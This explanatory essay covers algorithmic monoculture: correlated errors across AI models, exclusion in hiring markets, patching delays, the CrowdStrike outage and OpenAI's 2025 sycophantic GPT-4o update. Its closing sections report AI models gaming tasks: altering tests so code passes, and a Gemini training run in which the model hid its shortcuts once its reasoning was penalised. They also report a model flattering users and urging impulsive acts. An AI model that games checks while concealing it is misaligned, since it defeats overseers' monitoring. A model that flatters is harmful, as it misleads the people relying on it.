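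Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band, which made them less likely to compare a model with one derived from it. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that later stages of training make models more alike. Using Mamba, a network design quite different from that of most language models, did not seem to make the mistakes more varied.

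Similar mistakes make models less reliable at grading each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to it. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and scores remained after accounting for the accuracy of the models being graded. Kim and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which the judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have made the same mistake.

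Eckhardt and Lee's model can produce the link between accuracy and similarity even when developers are not converging on the same methods, so the link does not necessarily mean that they are. Suppose an early generation of models fails on 30% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and hard questions are again a tenth of the total. The correlation between two models' failures is only about 0.02. If a later generation fails on 1% of easy questions and still fails on 50% of hard ones, the correlation rises to 0.39. The developers have removed most of the scattered mistakes on easy questions, so most of the remaining mistakes are on questions that are hard for all the models.

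Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend. This is evidence against the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, but comparing harder with easier questions can miss other differences, such as how tempting a particular wrong answer is.

### Three models forecast the future

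Spiro looked for shared errors in a more practical task, forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, estimated the probability of a "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some of the outcomes had probably been in the models' training data, but removing 154 questions suspected of this hardly changed the average correlation.

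Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts their correlations with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The contrast is less convincing than it looks, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions separately pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of the forecasts is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

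Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore don't show by themselves that the models have the same bias. Comparing them with the human range doesn't show it either, because that range comes from earlier research, not the same 568 questions. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also found that the models were most biased on largely the same topics where human forecasters had been most biased before ChatGPT came out. This would make sense if the models had learned the bias from people's writing, but the comparison covers only five topics.

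### The dispute over the baseline

Whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models. The outcome that all forecasters share is one example of this general problem.

Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Exam writers try to prevent such an even spread by including wrong answers that look right. Suppose that on every HELM question, models that err choose one tempting option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. When two unconnected models both err, they will then give the same wrong answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or about 59%, of the time, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues observed. A mistake in the answer key could also make two models appear to share an error when both chose the correct answer.

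Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that allows for such differences. Two of them have a stake in the earlier work. Nikhil Garg was one of Kim's colleagues on the 2025 study, and Manish Raghavan helped to define algorithmic monoculture in the first place. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates a model's chance of getting an item right as:

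P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d measures how easy the item is, a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has an 84% chance of success on an item with d = 0, but only a 16% chance if d = −2. Jo and colleagues counted each answer option as a separate item, which gave 56,168 items for HELM, so a plausible wrong answer counts as an item that is hard to reject. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated between models.

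When every item was assigned the same difficulty, the models looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Once difficulty could vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Taken at face value, this means models agree mainly because some questions are easy and others are hard.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own answers, which can hide the excess agreement they were looking for. Suppose ten models all learned from the same flawed textbook and all get the same 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. An analyst who sees only these models will conclude that the 200 questions are extremely hard. The baseline will then predict all of these failures, leaving no excess agreement to explain. If the analyst adds ten models that learned from a different book and get most of the 200 right, the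 questions will look easier, and the first group's shared failures will exceed what the baseline predicts.

Jo and colleagues showed that this happens with real models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlation between them was little more than noise, even though models from one company are likely to share data and methods. As they added models from other companies, excess correlation between OpenAI's models appeared.

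The researchers repeated the test with 57 small models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. The random forests seemed unrelated when tested on their own, and looked correlated only after the researchers added other types of model for comparison.

Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some sufficiently complicated baseline will make the models look independent. An analyst could keep adding hidden traits to the questions until no excess agreement remained. The analyst can't tell from the data when to stop, so Jo and colleagues recommend choosing and defending the baseline on theoretical grounds, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

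It doesn't hold for HELM, and they leave the question open. Developers may have built different models that struggle with the same questions because those questions are hard, or models so similar that the questions only seem hard. Eckhardt and Lee's θ can't separate these explanations because it measures how often a given population of builders fails, whatever the reason.

The Hugging Face leaderboard has a more varied collection of models and gives a clearer result. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. These corresponded more closely to who had made the models and which families they belonged to than to strengths in subjects such as mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that the models share some structure that difficulty can't explain. Models in one family often descend from a common base, though, so the clusters may be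 better evidence about related models than about separately built ones.

Testing people on the same questions could give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. If most people find a question easy and every model gets it wrong, the models probably share a weakness. But the result would depend on which people took the test, and something that is easy for people may be hard for any computer program. A more direct test would be to build models that differ in one respect at a time, as Bommasani and colleagues did on a small scale, but training large models from scratch would be very expensive.

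### What the dispute means for users

Joint failures do the same damage whatever causes them. Knight and Leveson took this view of their 27 programs, because the reason the programs fail on the same input makes no difference to someone who relies on one in operation.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 documents through models from two developers, and the documents vary in difficulty as in the first example. Both models will fail on about 251 documents, rather than the 35 expected if their failures were independent. An analyst who adjusted for each document's difficulty would find no excess agreement, but the company would still have about 251 documents that neither model handled correctly.

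The same thing can happen to people who use different models if they run into the same hard input. When a confusing new tax rule comes into force, thousands of people may ask about it in the same week. If their question is one of the hard inputs, there is a 25% chance that both models get it wrong, and then switching between them helps nobody. But if people's questions are unrelated, their failures will be roughly independent, because the difficulty of one person's question doesn't affect the difficulty of another's.

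An attacker who could recognise the hard inputs and sent only those would make both models fail 25% of the time instead of 2.5%. An attack can therefore transfer between models even if input difficulty is the only thing connecting their failures.

The remedy depends on the cause. If both models misread a scanned invoice because the scan is illegible, a third model will probably misread it too, and the company needs a better scan or someone to phone the supplier. If both give the wrong date for a battle because they learned it from the same websites, a historian could correct them, and a model trained on different sources might too. A company can't determine from leaderboard statistics which kind of error it has. Reading a sample of the cases both models got wrong may be more useful, much as reading the students' code revealed the missing angle.

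## Harm from shared judgement when nothing breaks

The Irish blight and the Code Red worm each began at a particular time, and people could see the damage. A shared model can also do harm without an attack or a fault to repair. For example, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that firms can make worse hires overall by all adopting the same ranking, even when it is more accurate than their own.

### Two firms and one ranking

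In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither firm can see. A firm can make its own imperfect ranking or use a vendor's, which is more accurate. If both use the vendor's, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

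Suppose the candidates are Ann, Ben and Cal, worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a number φ, so a higher φ makes accurate rankings more likely. If φ is 2, the correct order has a probability of 8/21, each order with one wrong pair 4/21, each order with two wrong pairs 2/21, and the fully reversed order 1/21.

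Let φ be 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.15 for the vendor's. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm gets a better hire on average by using the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does. So both firms use it, and their hires average 6.17, although they would have averaged 6.21 without the vendor.

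The change helps the firm that hires first, whose average rises from 7.14 to 7.33, but the second firm's average falls from 5.27 to 5.00. If the first firm overlooks Ann, a second firm with its own ranking might still notice her, while one with the same ranking repeats the mistake. Ann goes unhired 12.9% of the time when the firms share a ranking, compared with 11.6% when they don't.

### How general the result is

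The theorem needs two main conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must still be better, on average, than the second person on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both will choose and that leaves them worse off.

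Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the Mallows model always meets these conditions. Oddly, though, in that model confusing two nearly equal candidates is no more likely than confusing an excellent one with a hopeless one. A more natural approach is to add random errors to the candidates' true values and rank the results. When the errors follow a bell curve, Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof that the conditions hold covers only three candidates. With another common error distribution and 15 candidates, a firm can do better by copying its rival's list than by using an equally accurate list of its own. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time by a lottery weighted towards better candidates, sharing a list makes no difference.

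The losses in the worked examples are small. Hires are 0.7% worse in the case of Ann, Ben and Cal, and the trap exists only if the vendor's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. If φ is lower, a firm whose rival uses the vendor does better with its own ranking. If φ is higher, the vendor's extra accuracy makes up for the repeated mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%.

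*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms each hire in their own interest, the total value of the people they hire is at most half lower than under the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The Kleinberg here is Robert, not Raghavan's co-author Jon.

The firms' actual hires are worth at least half as much as the people they would hire under the best arrangement. If rivals have already taken people worth at least half of the best arrangement's total value, those people are among the actual hires, which are therefore worth at least half too. Otherwise, people worth more than half are still available when the firms that would have hired them take their turns. Those firms could have got at least that much by switching to different advice, but they chose not to, so their actual hires must be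 worth at least as much.

This proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A ranking with a strong bias against some group can break the second assumption, and without it the loss has no limit.

### Rejected by everyone

A slightly worse average hire is mainly a problem for employers. Critics of monoculture worry more about systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker in a market rejects the same person. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten great candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, so its error rate is 20% whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two, no company accepts those candidates. If the rejected pairs don't overlap,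 at least two companies accept each of the ten.

Hedden and Raghavan recount a real case from the writer Cathy O'Neil. Firm after firm turned down Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had apparently scored him lower because of a mental health condition.

Exclusion can also come from a gap in shared data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers a small group of qualified people who may be missing from a training set. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Every model trained on that set may then reject the whole group while remaining highly accurate overall. If three firms each collected data on their own sample of 1,000 people, the chance that all three would miss the group is about 5%.

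Toups and colleagues compared nine commercial systems and found more shared failures than would be expected if the systems' errors were independent. They compared three competing systems on each of 11 collections of test items. The table shows three of the collections, and its third column is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Task (collection) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
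|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Sentiment of text (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

These errors show that switching products would have helped less often than the separate error rates suggest. The errors were on recordings, photographs and pieces of text, so nobody lost a job or a loan because of them.

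Improvements to individual products did little to reduce the errors they shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system improved on another sentiment dataset. It corrected 78 errors on items that both its rivals also got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of items that all three got wrong stayed the same. Across all such improvements, items that both rivals got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct.

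People make shared errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

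### Exclusion in hiring

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using their 20 language models' ratings of 60 résumés. In the largest version, 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

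The models' errors don't necessarily explain the whole difference. If all 20 firms judged applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interviews. The 0.3% figure describes firms that ignore the résumés altogether. The exclusion rate therefore measures how much the firms agree, whether or not they are right, and some of the 60 résumés may have been a poor fit for the job.

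*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model on the results of at least 50 people who already do the job, and the model either recommends an applicant or doesn't. The vendor keeps an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect applications to several employers even if their models differ.

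Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The models turn down 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, independent decisions would leave about 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second without a recommendation. These estimates are rough because some positions are much more selective than others, but the researchers allowed for that and still found more exclusion than independent decisions would produce.

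They contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, in which the rejections were close to independent. They suggest that the extra exclusion may come from relying on a single vendor. But the applicants in the earlier experiment were meant to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak ones for every company to reject, which weakens the contrast. The pymetrics records include no separate measure of ability, so we can't tell from them how many of the excluded people would have done the job well.

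When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply for only a few jobs. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that an applicant would need to try 25 related positions to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

These models are not foundation models, so the numbers may not carry over to hiring tools built on foundation models. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* that developers are now building hiring tools with language models.

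### Does sharing exclude more people?

If 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs and employers fill every job, 500 people will miss out whether or not the employers share a model. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) starts from this point and argues that a shared model can leave applicants better off on average. Kim and colleagues' firms interviewed only their top quarter of applicants, but a firm with a job to fill will go further down its list if its first choices take other jobs.

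In Peng and Garg's model, a firm sees each applicant's true value plus a random error. This error is the same at every firm if they share a model, but each firm has its own if they use separate models. A firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

When firms share a model, any applicant who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets it at their favourite firm. When firms use separate models, a strong applicant can miss out on the job they most wanted because of an unlucky score, and have to take another.

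Firms do worse with a shared model because one unlucky score shuts a strong applicant out of every firm, and one lucky score brings a weak applicant offers from all of them. With separate models, applicants get a score from each firm and are hired if their best score is above the cutoff. When there are many firms, strong and weak applicants both get some lucky scores, but the strong applicants' best scores are higher. As the number of firms grows, the jobs therefore go almost entirely to the strongest applicants. The same number of people are left out either way, but a shared model is more likely to leave out strong applicants.

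This advantage of separate models depends on very large errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if such errors are common enough, hiring with many separate models becomes close to a lottery. The claim that everyone gets their favourite firm also depends on the firms being equally popular. In Peng and Garg's simulations with more realistic preferences, applicants still did better under the shared model, though the result was less clear-cut.

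Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. As predicted, applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one language model. With the shared model, an applicant who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to find work as one who applied to a single firm. When firms chose at random, the ratio was about seven, so sharing a model reduced the advantage of people who could send many applications.

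In a smaller version with human ratings of the applicants, firms that used language models hired the fewest top applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the most when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, as it does for Ann, Ben and Cal when the vendor's φ is above 2.22.

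Whether sharing excludes more people therefore depends on whether decision-makers have a fixed number of places or a fixed standard. An employer with ten vacancies has a fixed number of places, while a lender that approves everyone above a certain score has a fixed standard. So, in effect, does a voice assistant that works for anyone whose speech it can recognise. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of reliable borrowers. If they share a model, 20% of reliable borrowers can't get a loan from any of them, but if their errors are independent, only 0.8% can't. However, independent errors also let more people who can't repay get loans. If each lender wrongly approves 20% of these people, about 49% of them will find a lender, compared with 20% under a shared model.

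Exclusion is worse if it falls on the same people every year, but Hedden and Raghavan show that variety doesn't always prevent this. Suppose two firms each have one job to fill. One ranks Ann first, Ben second and Cal third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order, so Ann and Cal are hired. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ann and Cal are hired again and Ben is left out again. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have left out someone different. The argument assumes that the shared ranking changes, which is less likely when a vendor reuses the same game results for 330 days.

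### People nobody tries

Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by another objection, that decision-makers who share a model may stop learning. Suppose employers know that half of the people they hire from one college do well. A new college's graduates do well 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. If employers try two of them, there is a 16% chance that both do badly (0.4²). If every employer then relies on the same record and hires whoever looks best, nobody will hire from the new college again or learn that its graduates are better. If five groups of employers each keep their own record and try two graduates, the chance that all five give up on the college is about 0.01% (0.16⁵).

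Hedden and Raghavan simulated a similar problem, in which 1,000 people took turns choosing between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. Dividing the people into more separate groups made their combined results identify the better option more often. But separate groups have less information for each decision, and somebody has to combine their results before society can learn from them.

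A shared model could avoid the problem if it were designed to recommend some people whose suitability is uncertain. But a recruiter with one job to fill has little reason to take that risk so that other recruiters can learn from the result.

### Why totals miss this harm

The corn blight of 1970 visibly shrank the national harvest. But when firms share a ranking, they may fill as many jobs as before with people who are almost as good on average. The harm falls on the people whom the shared mistakes keep out. An employer who turns Ann down can't tell that everyone else rejected her too. Kathleen Creel, who worked on both the 2023 and 2026 studies, told Stanford HAI that software providers may not know that their systems are all failing the same people.

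Averages can hide differences between groups in the same way. American regulators look for discrimination by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. Across all the pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that about 11% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The combined figures concealed these disparities, but this doesn't show that sharing a vendor caused them.

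Finding systemic exclusion requires tracking the same person across employers. The workforce data collected by American agencies can't be used for this because employers report totals without names. Bommasani and colleagues could do this only because a single vendor held the records for all 156 employers.

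## Repairing or breaking every copy at once

If pymetrics had found a fault in one of its games, it could have corrected the game for all 156 employers at once. 156 separate vendors would each have had to find and correct their own faults. This is the greatest advantage of uniformity, and the crop analogy leaves it out because nobody can repair a field of potatoes that already has blight. However, the supplier's control over every copy also means that it can break them all with a single bad change.

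### Potatoes, turnips and patches

In a 2004 ADTmag article, Mike Gunderloy objected to the monoculture analogy because software can be repaired. When blight arrives, he wrote, "your only hope is to eat turnips". But when the SQL Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software, the company's developers worked around the clock on a patch to fix the flaw. He also expected the thousands of hours Microsoft was spending on the next version to improve security more than random variation between copies would.

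The contrast is real, but Gunderloy exaggerates it. Crops can recover too, as American corn did when seed companies changed the seed after 1970. But the companies had to grow the new seed first, and farmers could use it only at planting time, whereas a patch takes minutes to copy and works on machines already in use. Slammer is also an awkward example for him, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the worm appeared, and many owners had not installed it.

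Slammer was typical in this respect. In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a speech for a debate with Microsoft's Scott Charney, Geer (2004) pointed out that every worldwide virus outbreak up to then had exploited a flaw that was already public, so defenders had some warning each time. Geer worried more about flaws that only attackers know, because nobody can patch those, however good the system for distributing patches.

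### The half-life of an unpatched flaw

Geer compared patching to vaccination and cited a finding by Qualys, a company that scans customers' computers for flaws. Unpatched machines decline with a half-life, as radioactive atoms do, so in each period of a certain length, owners patch half of the machines that still have the flaw. If the half-life is h days, the share of machines still exposed after t days is:

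share exposed = (1/2)^(t/h)

With a half-life of 30 days, a quarter of the machines are still exposed after 60 days and about 1.6% after 180. As Geer put it, "for constant effort you never finish". If a million machines had the flaw at the start, more than 15,000 would still be exposed after 180 days.

The curve has this shape if every unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch each day, here about 2.3%. In practice some owners patch much faster than others, so the machines that remain increasingly belong to slow owners, and the last few percent can take longer than the formula predicts.

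Patching against a worm also protects machines that don't have the patch. Suppose each infected machine would infect four others if all of them were vulnerable. Once three-quarters have the patch, each infected machine infects only one other on average, and the outbreak stops growing. If the share of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, this takes 60 days. An ordinary model error doesn't spread, so correcting it for three-quarters of users wouldn't protect the rest.

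Patching has not become quick since 2004. Qualys still collects the data, and it contributed more than a billion patching records to Verizon's annual report on data breaches (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). In 2025, according to CyberScoop's summary of the report, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known targets of attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only flaws that were fully fixed, so it makes patching look faster than it was. The credit-rating company Moody's reports a median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

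Attackers are much faster. Pogorelec (2026) reports that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. Even if half of all machines got a patch within 43 days, about 89% would still be exposed at the end of the first week.

The delay is partly because there are so many patches and partly because owners worry that an update will break something they rely on. Geer estimated that making sure older programs still work accounts for 80% of the labour cost of deploying a new version of Windows.

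### Which models a provider can replace

Users of a hosted model don't have to install anything, because their next requests go to the new version. Switching a very large service to the new version may take a day or so, but it doesn't leave many forgotten copies of the old one running.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Each user has to hear about the new version, download it, test it and switch. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old model has to repeat that work on the new one. Some people may prefer the old version because of its flaw, for example if it answers dangerous questions that the new one refuses. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute observed that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model the way OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025.

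No one can send a faulty update to a downloaded file, so a hospital that keeps its own copy has the same model whatever the developer does. A hospital that uses a hosted model gets both the provider's repairs and the provider's mistakes sooner.

### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon a small file describing new signs of attack to look for, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

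Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, about 24 times the number recorded for the Code Red worm. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and other large organisations. Airlines around the world cancelled 5,078 flights that day, 4.6% of those scheduled.

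Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others could not restart properly to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. If the disks were encrypted, someone also had to type a different 48-digit key into each machine. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

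CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says the crash occurred because the definition for this type of file listed 21 values for Falcon to compare, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never had to read it. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The software that checked files before release missed the error because it was also written to expect 21 values.

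CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages. Its own staff used a new version first, early adopters came next, and other customers could then choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company skipped these stages for files about new threats, so that it could respond quickly to attackers. Customers who had chosen to stay behind therefore received the faulty file along with everyone else. Updating late is usually less safe, but here it protected computers that happened to be switched off for those 78 minutes.

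After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending each of these files to a small group of machines first and then to progressively larger groups, pausing between groups to look for problems. It also gave customers more control over when they receive the files. The company corrected the count, added tests for the 21st value and made Falcon check the length of its list before reading from it.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

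OpenAI's faulty update was harder to notice because ChatGPT kept working. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was much more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

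OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The GPT‑4o update could have reached that many people, but the figure doesn't measure how many it harmed.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

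OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the test and trial results.

Those numbers were a poor guide to this fault. One training change had rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial then judged the model partly by whether people liked it, so a model that flattered users could do well in both training and the trial.

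Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written description of how its models should behave had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, so unclear aims were not the problem.

OpenAI promised several changes. It would treat problems of behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely, and it would test for sycophancy. It would give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even minor updates. (It had not announced this one because it expected the effects to be subtle.)

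In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed OpenAI's account and compared it to a good report on an outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". The two incidents were slow at different stages. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little more than an hour, but recovery took days because the damage was on customers' machines. OpenAI took about three days to recognise its fault and one more to reverse it, and it could not take back advice that people had already followed.

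### Repairing a model without finding the fault

CrowdStrike's engineers could identify their error as a 20 that should have been a 21. OpenAI could say only that the sycophancy probably came from a combination of changes, including the thumbs-up reward, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The system prompt, which is separate from the model's weights, may also have contributed. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had compared what he said were ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the rollback, and had found differences that could have encouraged flattery.

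A model's tendency to flatter comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights also affect its other answers. When an update made its model too flattering, OpenAI therefore made an emergency fix by restoring the old version, which also removed the update's improvements.

A developer who wants to keep the improvements without the flattery has to retrain the model. Retraining can change other behaviour, sometimes on seemingly unrelated subjects, as in the fine-tuning experiments. Testing each change separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose a developer will accept flattery in up to 10% of answers. The current model flatters in 2%, and each of three planned changes adds 4 percentage points. Each change alone would pass, at 6%, but all three together would raise the rate to 14%.

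The developer can catch this by running tests on the combined model, as OpenAI did, only if one of those tests measures flattery. Trying every combination beforehand is rarely practical, since ten changes make 1,013 combinations of two or more.

It is also harder to confirm that a model's fault is gone. CrowdStrike was able to say that the failure with this file could not happen again, because the program now checks the list before reading it. A developer that has retrained a model can only measure how often the behaviour still appears. If a model still flatters people in 1% of conversations, a test of 300 conversations has about a 5% chance of finding no flattery.

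Worse, a repair can remove the signs of a fault without fixing it. Google found an example by accident. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for bad behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. For instance, a model asked to fix a faulty program might instead alter the tests so that the program passes.

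Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words connected with hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working well, even though the solutions suggested that the problem was getting worse.

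Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 112 of them. If the total then rose by 26%, to 1,260, and 36.4% of those went unmentioned, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, to about 459.

This was a small run, and Google did not use the resulting model in any product. Still, there is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. A developer that tried to stop shortcuts by penalising any mention of them could expect something similar, although Google was not trying to repair a fault.

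OpenAI's Sunday night change to the system prompt had a milder version of this weakness. It reduced the flattery quickly, which made it a sensible emergency measure, but it left the weights unchanged. A different prompt might have brought the behaviour back, as with the model that preferred wolves.

Retraining can still reduce a fault across a generation of models, even if developers never locate it. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But each new model is a replacement, not a corrected copy, so a business that relied on the old one has to check again that its tasks still work.

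### Small groups first

CrowdStrike's main remedy was staged release, which means sending an update to a few users before the rest. If the company had sent the faulty update of July 2024 to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the problem would have been obvious.

Staged release would probably have helped little with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI did try the update on a small group first, and the group liked it. A longer trial with the same measurements might only have made the company more confident. Staged release limits the damage from a fault only if someone can recognise the fault in the first group.

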